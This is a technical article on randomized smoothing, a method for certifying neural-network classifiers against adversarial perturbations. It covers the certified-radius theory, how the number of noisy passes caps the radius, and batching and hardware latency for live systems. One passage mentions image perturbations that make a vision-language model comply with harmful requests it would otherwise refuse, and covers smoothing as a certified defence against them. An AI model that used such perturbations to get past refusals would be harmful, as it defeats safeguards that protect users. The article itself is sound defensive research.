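# Latency of randomized smoothing in real-time and interactive systems

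## What randomized smoothing computes and what a latency budget is

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably stable against small changes to its input. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as an image to one of a fixed set of classes. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common class. The share of copies that agree also determines a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Each guarantee usually takes thousands to a hundred thousand runs of the classifier, while vehicles, robots and online services often have to answer within tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

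Randomized smoothing defends against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that make a network return a wrong class. An attacker with knowledge of an ordinary image classifier can usually construct one. Many defences train the network to withstand known attacks, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attacks later broke most of them. Testing such a defence can show only that a particular attack failed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change up to a stated size will alter the network's prediction, whether an attacker or a faulty sensor caused it. Before randomized smoothing, such proofs worked only for networks too small to handle ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Smoothing works on larger networks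 because it needs only their outputs.

### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary network, called the base classifier f. An input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image. The procedure makes a noisy copy of x by adding to each number an independent random amount ε, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The developer chooses the noise level σ once and uses it for all inputs. One run of f on one noisy copy is called a noisy pass.

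The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

The probability of that class is the top-class probability, p_A. For a neural network, nobody can calculate p_A exactly, because that would mean averaging over every possible noise pattern. Randomized smoothing instead estimates p_A by sampling, which takes most of the computing time.

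The noise is far larger than the perturbations it guards against, and the base classifier f has to classify images accurately despite it. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that the certificates shrink sharply when developers train f only on clean images, so in practice they also add noise during training. More noise allows larger guarantees but destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier classified 67% of images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.00.

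### The guarantee

Cohen and colleagues proved that whenever p_A is above ½, g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

R is the certified radius, measured as a Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values). Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to the matching z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.841) ≈ 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.9987) ≈ 3. An even split of the votes therefore gives a radius of 0, and each further σ of radius requires f to be wrong on a much smaller share of noisy copies, which is why large radii need so many samples.

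The proof asks how badly f could behave, given only its value of p_A at x. Suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies then moves with it, from one centred on x to one centred on x + δ. The set of points that f assigns to the top class holds a share p_A of the old cloud, and the attack can succeed only if it holds half of the new cloud or less. The worst possible set is therefore the one that loses the most probability in the move. When a Gaussian cloud shifts, the ratio of new to old density at a point depends only on how far the point lies along the direction of δ. The points that lose most are those furthest back, so the worst set consists of everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (The formal version of this step is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests.)

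For the set behind the boundary to contain a share p_A of the original cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in front of x. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, the set contains a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the new cloud, which is above one half if and only if ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because the guarantee holds within this radius for the worst f, it holds for every f, so the proof needs no assumption about the network's design.

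The full theorem also uses the probability p_B of the runner-up class and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). The shorter formula above is the two-class bound, which assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, so p_B = 1 − p_A. This can understate the radius but never overstate it. Cohen and colleagues observed that most of the remaining votes tend to go to one class.

The bound is also provably tight. For any shift longer than R, some base classifier with the same class probabilities at x has a smoothed answer that changes. A larger radius at the same σ therefore requires a higher p_A or more knowledge about f.

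The guarantee applies to g, not f, so it does not cover a system that runs f once on the clean input and returns that answer. Because g can also be stable but wrong, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

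Two sampling procedures from the same paper apply the theorem. One of them, PREDICT, returns a class without a radius. It makes n noisy passes, counts the votes for each class and compares the two highest counts. A two-sided binomial test then gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided. If that probability is no greater than α, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains and returns no class. The failure probability α, commonly 0.001, caps the chance that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x). With 100 votes shared between two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class if the split is 67 to 33 but abstains if it is 66 to 34.

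An attacker who cannot change g's answer may still be able to make PREDICT abstain often, by finding a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius that brings the vote close to even.

CERTIFY returns a class together with a radius, in four steps:

1. Run f on a small number n₀ of noisy copies and take the most frequent class as a guess at the top class. Cohen and colleagues used n₀ = 100.
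2. Run f on n new noisy copies and count the number k on which it returns the guessed class. Their default was n = 100,000.
3. From k and n, calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). If not, abstain.

The two samples have to be separate. The class that wins a vote has, on average, received more votes than its true probability would predict, and a bound computed from the same votes would be inflated by the excess. Choosing the class first and then drawing new noise removes the problem. If step 1 wrongly picks a class whose true probability is one half or less, the bound in step 3 will also be at most one half and CERTIFY will abstain, except with probability at most α.

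Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934 for bounding an unknown probability from a count. Each noisy pass returns the guessed class with probability p, like a toss of a biased coin. The lower bound is the value of p at which a count of k or more would occur with probability exactly α. Any smaller p would make such a count less likely. Lin and colleagues write the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which statistical software calculates in one call. The method is exact, so it remains valid for small n, though a small sample lowers the bound and shortens the radius.

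Suppose a photograph is certified with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The most frequent class among the first 100 noisy copies is "traffic light". In the second sample, f returns "traffic light" 99,000 times out of 100,000. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.98899, Φ⁻¹(0.98899) is 2.290, and the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.290 ≈ 0.57. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach that distance by changing a single value by about 146 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by between four and five levels each. No such change can move g away from "traffic light". If f had returned "traffic light" only 50,400 times, the bound would have been about 0.499 and CERTIFY would have abstained, even though "traffic light" would still have been the most frequent class.

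This certificate took 100,100 noisy passes. It also carries the failure probability α, which applies separately to each input. A camera recording 15 frames a second produces 1,000 frames in 67 seconds, so α = 0.001 permits, on average, up to one invalid certificate in that time. An invalid certificate overstates what the votes can support, but the answer may still be correct. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a rival method whose guarantees don't depend on chance, treats this rate as disqualifying for security-critical uses. Lowering α without shrinking the radius takes more noisy passes.

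### Latency, throughput and deadlines

Latency is the time between the arrival of an input and the return of an answer. A latency budget is the most time a system may take. Throughput is the number of network runs a machine completes per second, and it can improve while latency gets worse. *GDEV-AI* (2026), a study of neural networks on server processors, measured both for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. On a recent Intel processor, one image took a median of 24.8 milliseconds, or about 40 images a second. A batch of eight images took 174.3 milliseconds, or about 46 images a second. Throughput rose by roughly 14%, but each image's answer took seven times as long to arrive.

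Averages and medians also hide the slow cases. Tail latency is the response time that only a small, stated share of requests exceeds. If the 99th-percentile latency is one second, one request in a hundred takes longer. In an example from *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013), a server usually responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more for one request in a hundred. If each request has to wait for 100 such servers working in parallel, 63% of requests take more than a second. A vote spread over many machines can be delayed in the same way, because the count is incomplete until the last noisy pass comes back. For driving perception, *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from a consortium of chip and car companies, scores hardware by its 99.9th-percentile latency.

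*RTGPU* (Gheibi-Fetrat, Ahmadi-Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) classifies real-time systems as hard, firm or soft according to the consequences of a missed deadline. In a hard system, such as flight control, a miss can be catastrophic. In a firm system, the late result is worthless but nothing else fails. A soft system, such as video streaming, tolerates occasional misses with some loss of quality.

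A good average latency doesn't show that a system will meet hard deadlines. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) requires every hard task to finish in time even if each of its parts takes its worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long the part can run. The scheduler may delay, cancel or reject soft tasks to meet this requirement. Guaranteeing that tasks finish in time is harder on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, because manufacturers design them for throughput and their run times vary with whatever else is running on the chip.

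### The argument against live use

Papers on faster smoothing often assume that the standard method is too slow for live systems. The implicit argument has three premises.

1. Protection requires a certificate for every live input. Lin and colleagues write that in robotics, autonomous vehicles and similar settings decisions "must be certified at the point of use".
2. A certificate requires thousands of noisy passes. Lin and colleagues put the usual number between 10,000 and 100,000, *LipNeXt* at thousands to tens of thousands, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) at tens or hundreds of thousands.
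3. That many passes cannot finish before the deadline. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, call the overhead "prohibitive" where latency matters and give autonomous driving and speech recognition as examples. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, see the same difficulty for autonomous vehicles and live video analysis.

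If all three premises hold, randomized smoothing cannot be used in real time.

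## How the number of noisy passes limits the certified radius

A certificate requires thousands of noisy passes only when the certified radius is large. Ten passes can produce a valid certificate, but its radius will be close to zero. The number of passes n sets a maximum radius, however good the base classifier is. Most inputs have a radius below that maximum because the classifier predicts a different class on some passes.

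### The ceiling

Suppose f returns the guessed class on all n noisy copies in CERTIFY's second sample. If the true probability of that class is p, a unanimous vote occurs with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to α gives the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, α^(1/n). The radius formula then gives

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This is the largest radius that n passes can certify, because no vote can be better than unanimous. Cohen and colleagues reach the same expression by considering a base classifier f that always returns the same class. Its smoothed classifier never changes its prediction, however large the perturbation, but a finite sample cannot rule out that f misclassifies a small share of noisy copies. With α = 0.001, n unanimous votes rule out error shares above roughly 6.9/n, and the largest certifiable radius grows with n as follows.

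| Noisy passes n | Lower bound on p_A | Ceiling | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | below 0.5 | none: CERTIFY abstains | none |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Each tenfold increase in n, the number of noisy passes, adds less to the certified radius than the one before. The minimum number of passes is 40 for a radius of 1σ, 301 for 2σ, 5,114 for 3σ, about 218,000 for 4σ and about 24 million for 5σ.

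Cohen and colleagues estimated that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 10⁵ samples, and later papers often repeat the figure. The order of magnitude is right, but the exact number is more than twice as large, and 100,000 passes reach only 3.81σ. Their calculation assumed the most favourable votes possible and concerned only this one very large radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* misdescribes it as a worst-case analysis in which certification needs at least 10,000 to 100,000 samples.

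The failure probability α matters much less than n when n is large. The ceiling depends on α and n only through ln(1/α)/n, so cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million has the same effect as halving n. This lowers the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.64σ at n = 100,000, but from 1.50σ to 1.13σ, about a quarter, at n = 100. A camera system that certifies every frame and needs very few invalid certificates therefore loses the largest share of its certified radius when it has time for only a few passes.

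For a fixed n, better statistics can raise the ceiling only slightly. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that Clopper–Pearson intervals are the shortest deterministic intervals possible. A randomized version does a little better. It draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and, after a unanimous vote, uses (α/W)^(1/n) as the bound. With W at its median of 0.5, the ceiling rises from 1.50σ to 1.55σ at n = 100, and from 3.81σ to 3.84σ at n = 100,000. Voráček proves that no other valid interval improves on this one.

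### Votes that disagree

When some votes go to other classes, the lower bound falls below the observed vote share by a margin that shrinks as the number of passes, n, grows. According to Voráček, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n when only a handful of votes go to other classes, and in proportion to 1/√n when many do, in which case halving it takes four times as many passes.

The number of passes needed to certify a given radius depends on how far p_A lies above the value that the radius requires. For a radius of 1σ, the lower bound on p_A has to reach 0.841. An input on which f never errs can reach it with 40 passes. With a typical draw of votes, it takes about 100 passes if p_A is 0.95, about 350 if it is 0.90 and about 17,000 if it is 0.85. If p_A is below 0.841, no number of passes is enough. A fixed n thus wastes passes on easy inputs and on inputs that can't be certified at that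 radius, so some methods choose n separately for each input.

Part of the shortfall comes from the two-class formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the formula with a separate runner-up probability can certify a radius even when p_A is below one half. If p_A is 0.45 and the runner-up's probability is 0.20, this formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the two-class formula certifies nothing. The gain is largest at high noise levels, where votes are spread over many classes. It disappears at the ceiling, where the vote is unanimous, because the upper bound on the runner-up's probability is still 1 − α^(1/n), the same value the two-class formula uses.

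### A scaling law for the average radius

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, estimate how much radius a smaller sample loses across a whole set of inputs. Their result is that the average radius from n passes is about

1 − 1.64·z_α/√n

times the average radius that unlimited passes would give. Here z_α is Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), which is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The formula then becomes 1 − 5.4/√n, or 95% of the full average at n = 10,000, 83% at 1,000 and 46% at 100.

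In their derivation, Seferis and colleagues first replace the Clopper–Pearson bound with a normal approximation, p_A − z_α√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n). They then approximate Φ⁻¹(p) as (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135)/0.1975 and keep only the terms proportional to 1/√n. The noise level σ cancels out, and the relative loss for one input equals 0.135·z_α/√n multiplied by a function of p_A alone. They treat that function as nearly constant, at about 12.14, for all p_A above 0.8, and 0.135 × 12.14 gives the 1.64.

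The law assumes that nearly all inputs have p_A above 0.8, and its normal approximation needs n of at least 30 and a p_A that is not too close to 0 or 1. If p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the constant rises from 1.64 to 2. Below 30 passes, the formula gives a negative radius, although 25 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.70σ.

Seferis and colleagues tested the law on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had released. They used every 20th test image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and every 100th from ImageNet. With α = 0.001 they measured these average radii:

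| Noisy passes n | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | ImageNet, σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.095 | 0.148 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.206 | 0.202 | 0.155 | 0.241 | 0.313 |
| 100 | 0.121 | 0.203 | 0.276 | 0.284 | 0.208 | 0.326 | 0.425 |
| 250 | 0.154 | 0.258 | 0.354 | 0.371 | 0.266 | 0.414 | 0.537 |
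| 500 | 0.174 | 0.292 | 0.395 | 0.410 | 0.301 | 0.471 | 0.603 |
| 1,000 | 0.192 | 0.319 | 0.430 | 0.448 | 0.333 | 0.602 | 0.663 |
| 10,000 | 0.238 | 0.385 | 0.501 | 0.513 | 0.477 | 0.734 | 0.875 |

On CIFAR-10, the law predicts well what share of the average radius at 10,000 passes remains with 1,000 or 100 passes. It predicts 88% for 1,000 passes and 49% for 100, and the measured shares are 81–87% and 51–55%, depending on σ. At 50 passes, the law underestimates the share. For σ = 0.25, it predicts 25%, but the measured share is 39%.

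The three ImageNet values at n = 10,000 probably belong to n = 100,000. They almost exactly match the averages that other researchers have published for n = 100,000, and Seferis and colleagues describe the drop on ImageNet as one from 100,000 passes to 100. The 0.602 at σ = 0.50 also looks wrong, because it is 28% above the value at 500 passes, while the values in the other two ImageNet columns rise by 10–11% over the same step.

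The law is least accurate for the inputs that f classifies most reliably. As p_A approaches 1, the true radius keeps growing, but the maximum radius that a fixed number of passes can certify stays the same. An input with p_A = 0.9999 has a true radius of 3.72σ, but 1,000 passes can certify at most 2.46σ, which is 66% of the true radius rather than the 83% given by the law. This gap is hard to see in an average over many inputs, because inputs with moderate p_A lose less of their radius.

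*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Seferis and others, relaxes the assumptions. The same formula now needs p_A to lie mostly above 0.7, but p_A can have any distribution there. The ratio of the formula's values at n and N passes predicts what a developer would gain by moving from n to N. The paper says that the ratio also holds for single inputs, but the example of p_A = 0.9999 contradicts this.

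The 2025 experiments used LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers written prompts about images. Attackers can alter an image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The researchers added noise to the image and had a second model, Gemma 2, judge each answer harmful or harmless, so each answer counted as a vote for one of two classes. On average, 100 answers gave about 60% of the radius from 1,000 answers and about half of the radius from 10,000. The law predicts 55% and 49%. The radius remains valid if the judge makes mistakes, provided that it errs less than half the time and is equally likely to err in either direction.

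### Average radius and certified accuracy

The average certified radius is the mean radius over a test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Certified accuracy, which is usually the measure that matters for a deployed system, counts only the inputs that reach a required radius. If the system has to withstand changes of size 0.75, an input certified to 0.60 does not count, and an input certified to 0.90 counts the same as one certified to 0.75.

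Using fewer noisy passes can reduce the average certified radius only slightly yet eliminate all certified accuracy at the radius an application requires. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports 32.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.75 for a CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, using n = 100,000. With 1,000 passes, the scaling law predicts that the average radius falls by only 16%, but the largest radius that can be certified is now 0.62, so certified accuracy at 0.75 falls to zero. The same problem affects the best-known ImageNet result, Cohen and colleagues' 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. That result also used σ = 0.25, so the radius is 2σ and certifying it takes at least 301 passes; with 100 passes, certified accuracy at that radius is zero.

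Seferis and colleagues also showed that if p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the loss of certified accuracy is at most z_α/√n, or about 10 percentage points at n = 1,000. The CIFAR-10 network above loses 32 points because its values of p_A are not spread evenly. Many lie very close to 1, where the ceiling limits the certified radius. The 2025 paper makes a weaker claim, which covers only the average loss when the required value of p_A is drawn evenly from 0.5 to 1. Radii too large to certify with 1,000 passes correspond to only 1.4% of that range, so losing all of them hardly changes the average. The paper also reports that LLaVA loses about 10% of its certified accuracy with 80 to 100 samples instead of 1,000, but this too is an average over radii and gives little information about the loss at any particular required radius.

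Changing n can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher average certified radius. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers at σ = 1 on a data set with two equally common classes. One always returns the same class, so its votes are unanimous and it is right half the time. The other is right on every input, with p_A = 0.9. The constant classifier has the higher average at 50 passes (0.565 against 0.544), the lower at 100 (0.750 against 0.756) and the higher again at 200 (0.913 against 0.909). At n = 200 and a required radius of 0.5, the second classifier would correctly certify nearly every input, and the constant one only half.

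The use of average certified radius as a metric has also shaped which networks are available. Sun and colleagues reviewed ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that claimed the best results with customized models, and seven based the claim on average radius alone. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the average as raising it from zero to 0.76, so training methods that score well concentrate on inputs that are already easy. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, one such method raises the average radius from 0.562 to 0.757 but lowers the share of images classified correctly from 68.7% to 62.3%. Much of the gain comes from radii that only large samples can certify. For systems with varying sample sizes, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of p_A, measured with a large n, from which a developer could calculate the certified accuracy for any smaller n.

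A developer who needs a fixed radius from fewer passes can also raise σ, because the same radius is then a smaller multiple of the noise level. Sun and colleagues' results for ordinary noise training on CIFAR-10 show the drawback. The last column is estimated by interpolating between the radii they list.

| σ | Correct at radius 0 | Certified at 0.75, n = 100,000 | Certified at 0.75, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
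| 0.25 | 81.3% | 32.4% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 68.7% | 34.0% | about 30% |
| 1.00 | 51.5% | 29.4% | about 26% |

Doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.50 restores nearly all of the certified accuracy at this radius but lowers ordinary accuracy by 12.6 percentage points. The best noise level therefore depends on the number of passes, and a network tuned for 100,000 passes is likely to be wrong for a live system.

### Does a hundredfold reduction allow real-time certification?

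The hope that smaller samples could make certification practical in live systems goes back to a conference poster by Seferis, Kollias and Burton (2023), *Randomized Smoothing (almost) in Real Time?*. They found that the average radius falls by "not too large" an amount even with a hundredth of the samples or fewer, and suggested that this might allow real-time certification "under suitable settings". The 2024 paper reports a usual loss of about 20% for samples 10 to 100 times smaller. The 2025 paper describes the loss as minimal for samples 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

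The effect of cutting the number of noisy passes a hundredfold depends on the starting number. Going from 100,000 passes to 1,000 lowers the average certified radius by about 16%, while going from 10,000 to 100 lowers it by nearly half. A thousandfold cut, from 100,000 to 100, also lowers it by nearly half.

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 passes on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* estimates that certifying 50,000 images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. At the same speed, 1,000 passes would take 1.1 seconds and 100 passes would take 0.11 seconds. On that hardware, 1,000 passes would exceed a budget of a few hundred milliseconds, while 100 passes would meet it but limit the certified radius to 1.5σ.

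CERTIFY uses separate passes to guess the class before it computes the bound, and these matter when the sample is small. Cohen and colleagues' default of 100 is negligible when the bound uses 100,000 passes, but it doubles the total when the bound uses only 100. The procedure Seferis and colleagues published avoids the extra passes by choosing the class and computing the bound from the same votes. The chance of an invalid certificate can then exceed α, up to about twice α when two classes are evenly matched.

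The "suitable settings" are those in which the required radius is no more than about 1σ and the network is reliable under noise. A system that has to withstand changes of size 0.5 and uses σ = 0.5 can certify an input with 100 passes if at least 95 votes agree. With 100 passes, Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with ordinary noise training would correctly classify and certify about 30% of images at this radius, compared with 45.7% at 100,000 passes. Using a thousandth as many passes would therefore reduce certified accuracy by about a third at this radius, and to zero at a required radius of 0.8.

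## How batching turns noisy passes into seconds

Whether thousands of noisy passes can finish before a live system's deadline depends on how many a machine runs at once. Each pass draws its own noise and doesn't depend on the results of the others, and PREDICT and CERTIFY use only the final vote counts. A processor can therefore stack many noisy copies of the input into a batch and run them together.

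The noisy copies in a batch must not influence one another. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the statistics require each output of f to be independent of earlier inputs and outputs. In practice, the usual cause of violations is batch normalization, which rescales values by their average in ResNet-50 and many other networks. During training, that average comes from the current batch, so each copy affects the others. For the vote, the network must use fixed averages stored after training.

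### The latency formula

A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units. As long as some of them are idle, adding copies to a batch costs little extra time. Once all of them are busy, twice as many copies take about twice as long. A batch of b copies therefore takes roughly c + b/v seconds, where c is a fixed cost per batch and v is the throughput of the full processor. A vote of n passes needs n/b batches, so its latency is about

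n/v + c·n/b.

With large batches the second term is small, so latency is roughly the number of noisy passes, n, divided by throughput. Running passes in parallel raises throughput, but latency still grows in proportion to n.

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with ResNet-50, or about 900 passes a second. Their CIFAR-10 network, which has 110 layers but handles much smaller images, took 15 seconds, or about 6,700 passes a second. They measured both times on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card. Finishing 100,000 passes in 100 milliseconds would require a million passes a second, about 1,100 times the ImageNet speed and 150 times the CIFAR-10 speed.

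The same card took 0.15 seconds for a PREDICT vote of 100 passes on ImageNet. At 900 passes a second, the vote would have taken 0.11 seconds. The difference is probably due to fixed overhead, which makes up a larger share of the time in a short vote.

### Small batches and memory

According to the 2025 version of NVIDIA's *AI Inference* page, one H200 data-center GPU runs ResNet-50 on 8 images in 0.38 milliseconds and on 128 images in 1.96 milliseconds. Sixteen times as many images take about five times as long. A straight line through the two points gives a fixed time of 0.27 milliseconds per batch plus 0.013 milliseconds per image, so starting a batch takes as long as processing about 21 images.

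Batching helps randomized smoothing more than it helps ordinary live classification. A camera delivers one frame at a time, and a system that runs f once on each frame leaves most of a GPU idle. A smoothed classifier runs f on many noisy copies of each frame, which can be processed as a batch. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer module for robots and other machines, ResNet-50 takes 0.64 milliseconds for a single image but processes 6,424 images a second in large batches, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks*. At that throughput, 100 noisy passes take about 16 milliseconds, or 24 times as long as a single pass run alone.

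Larger networks gain less from batching because each image already occupies more of the processor. On a B200, the H200's successor, raising the batch from 8 to 128 images triples ResNet-50's throughput. For ViT Large, a much bigger network, going from 8 to 64 images raises throughput by only 64%.

Memory limits how large a batch can be. An ImageNet-sized input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, which take up 0.6 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. A hundred thousand noisy copies would fill 60 gigabytes. The network's intermediate results take up more. ResNet-50's first layer alone turns each copy into about 800,000 values, or 321 gigabytes for all hundred thousand copies. The RTX 2080 Ti has 11 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141.

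The software therefore splits the vote into batches and needs to keep only the count for each class between them, so memory limits the batch size b but not the total number of copies n. Voráček and Hein used batches of 1,000 copies for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet on a V100, a data-center GPU from 2017.

The batch size with the highest throughput can be too large for the latency budget. The current version of NVIDIA's *AI Inference* lists ViT Base, a mid-sized vision network, at 9,366 images a second on a B200, but in batches of 2,048 that take 219 milliseconds each. A 100-millisecond budget would run out before the first batch returned any votes, so a live system would have to use smaller batches and accept somewhat lower throughput.

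### Current processors

ResNet-50 is the best network for comparing these processors with the 2019 card, because Cohen and colleagues used it and hardware makers long used it as a standard test. In round 4.1 of MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark, NVIDIA reported 756,960 images a second on eight H200s, or about 94,600 per processor. NVIDIA still described ResNet-50 as one of the data-center tests in April 2025, but its tables for round 6.1 no longer include it.

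The table applies the latency formula to these figures. The last column gives the largest radius that CERTIFY could reach in 100 milliseconds at α = 0.001 if all votes agreed and every pass counted towards the bound.

| Hardware running ResNet-50 | Passes per second | Time for 100,000 passes | Passes in 100 ms | Ceiling in 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti, 2019 timing | 910 | 110 s | 91 | 1.45σ |
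| Jetson Orin NX | 2,641 | 38 s | 264 | 1.95σ |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 6,424 | 16 s | 642 | 2.30σ |
| One H200 | 94,620 | 1.06 s | 9,462 | 3.18σ |
| Eight H200s | 756,960 | 0.13 s | 75,696 | 3.74σ |

One H200 still takes ten times the 100-millisecond budget to compute a standard certificate. Eight exceed the budget by about a third, and eleven would meet it if throughput grew in proportion. Certification with 1,000 passes does fit the budget on data-center hardware. One H200 completes them in about 11 milliseconds at full throughput, or 16 milliseconds in batches of 128. The AGX Orin takes 156 milliseconds and the smaller Orin NX takes 379.

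Software and lower numerical precision account for part of the hundredfold gain between the 2019 card and the H200. Cohen and colleagues timed research code, whereas NVIDIA tunes its software for each benchmark and often stores numbers in eight bits instead of 32. With such optimizations, even an AGX Orin limited to about 24 watts runs 3,526 images a second, nearly four times the rate measured on the desktop card.

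The guarantee holds for any base classifier, including one that uses eight-bit arithmetic. But the eight-bit network is a different base classifier from the 32-bit version, so a certificate for one does not carry over to the other. A developer has to run the certification on the same eight-bit network that will answer live requests. The benchmark also measures accuracy only on clean photographs, so it doesn't show how well the eight-bit network classifies noisy ones.

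The table's times are also optimistic because they apply only when the processor has no other work, and larger base classifiers cancel much of the gain. At the throughput NVIDIA currently lists for ViT Base on a B200, 100,000 passes would take 10.7 seconds and 1,000 would take 107 milliseconds.

### Splitting one vote over several processors

The vote is easy to split across m processors. Each one receives the input, runs n/m noisy passes and sends back its count for each class. For ImageNet that is 1,000 numbers, so each processor sends little data.

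The gain from splitting passes across processors shrinks when each processor receives too few to fill it. In the H200 timings, 100 passes take about 1.6 milliseconds on one processor and about 0.45 milliseconds spread over eight, which is three and a half times faster rather than eight times. Sending the input out and collecting the counts adds more time. Splitting therefore helps most when n is in the thousands.

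The processors must also draw different noise. Random number generators start from a number called a seed, and two generators with the same seed produce the same sequence. If eight processors share a seed, they return eight copies of the same votes. CERTIFY then counts 12,500 distinct passes as 100,000 and reports a radius that the evidence doesn't support, with no sign of the error in its output.

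If one slow processor is delaying the count, the system can stop counting at the deadline and calculate the bound from the votes that have arrived, with n reduced accordingly. This is valid as long as votes for one class are no more likely to be late than votes for another. Ordinary image classifiers meet this condition because they perform the same calculations whatever the noise.

### The cost of generating noise

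Each noisy pass on an ImageNet image needs 150,528 random values. Voráček and Hein measured the time per image for four ways of supplying these values on a single V100.

| Source of the noise | CIFAR-10, 100,000 passes | ImageNet, 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian noise | 9.82 s | 8.65 s |
| Special noise, each batch applied to all images before the next | 9.87 s | 8.67 s |
| Special noise, loaded from files for every image | 10.47 s | 12.36 s |
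| Special noise, new for every image | 31.70 s | 129 s |

The threefold slowdown on CIFAR-10 and the fifteenfold slowdown on ImageNet come from a special sampler that Voráček and Hein wrote to fix a flaw in the standard procedure. The sampler produced roughly 13 million values a second, so the time it adds depends on the size of the image and hardly at all on the network. The standard procedure also draws new noise for every image, but it is as fast as the version that shares noise between images, so generating ordinary Gaussian noise took too little time to notice on this processor.

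The flaw comes from rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so when it adds noise to a pixel value, the rounded sum can carry a trace of the original value. A base classifier built to detect this trace can obtain a false certificate. In Voráček and Hein's simplest example, the input is a single number and σ is 0.5. The standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around the value 210/255, yet the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is 0.82 away. Their sampler avoids the problem by drawing noisy pixel values directly as whole brightness levels, using random integers.

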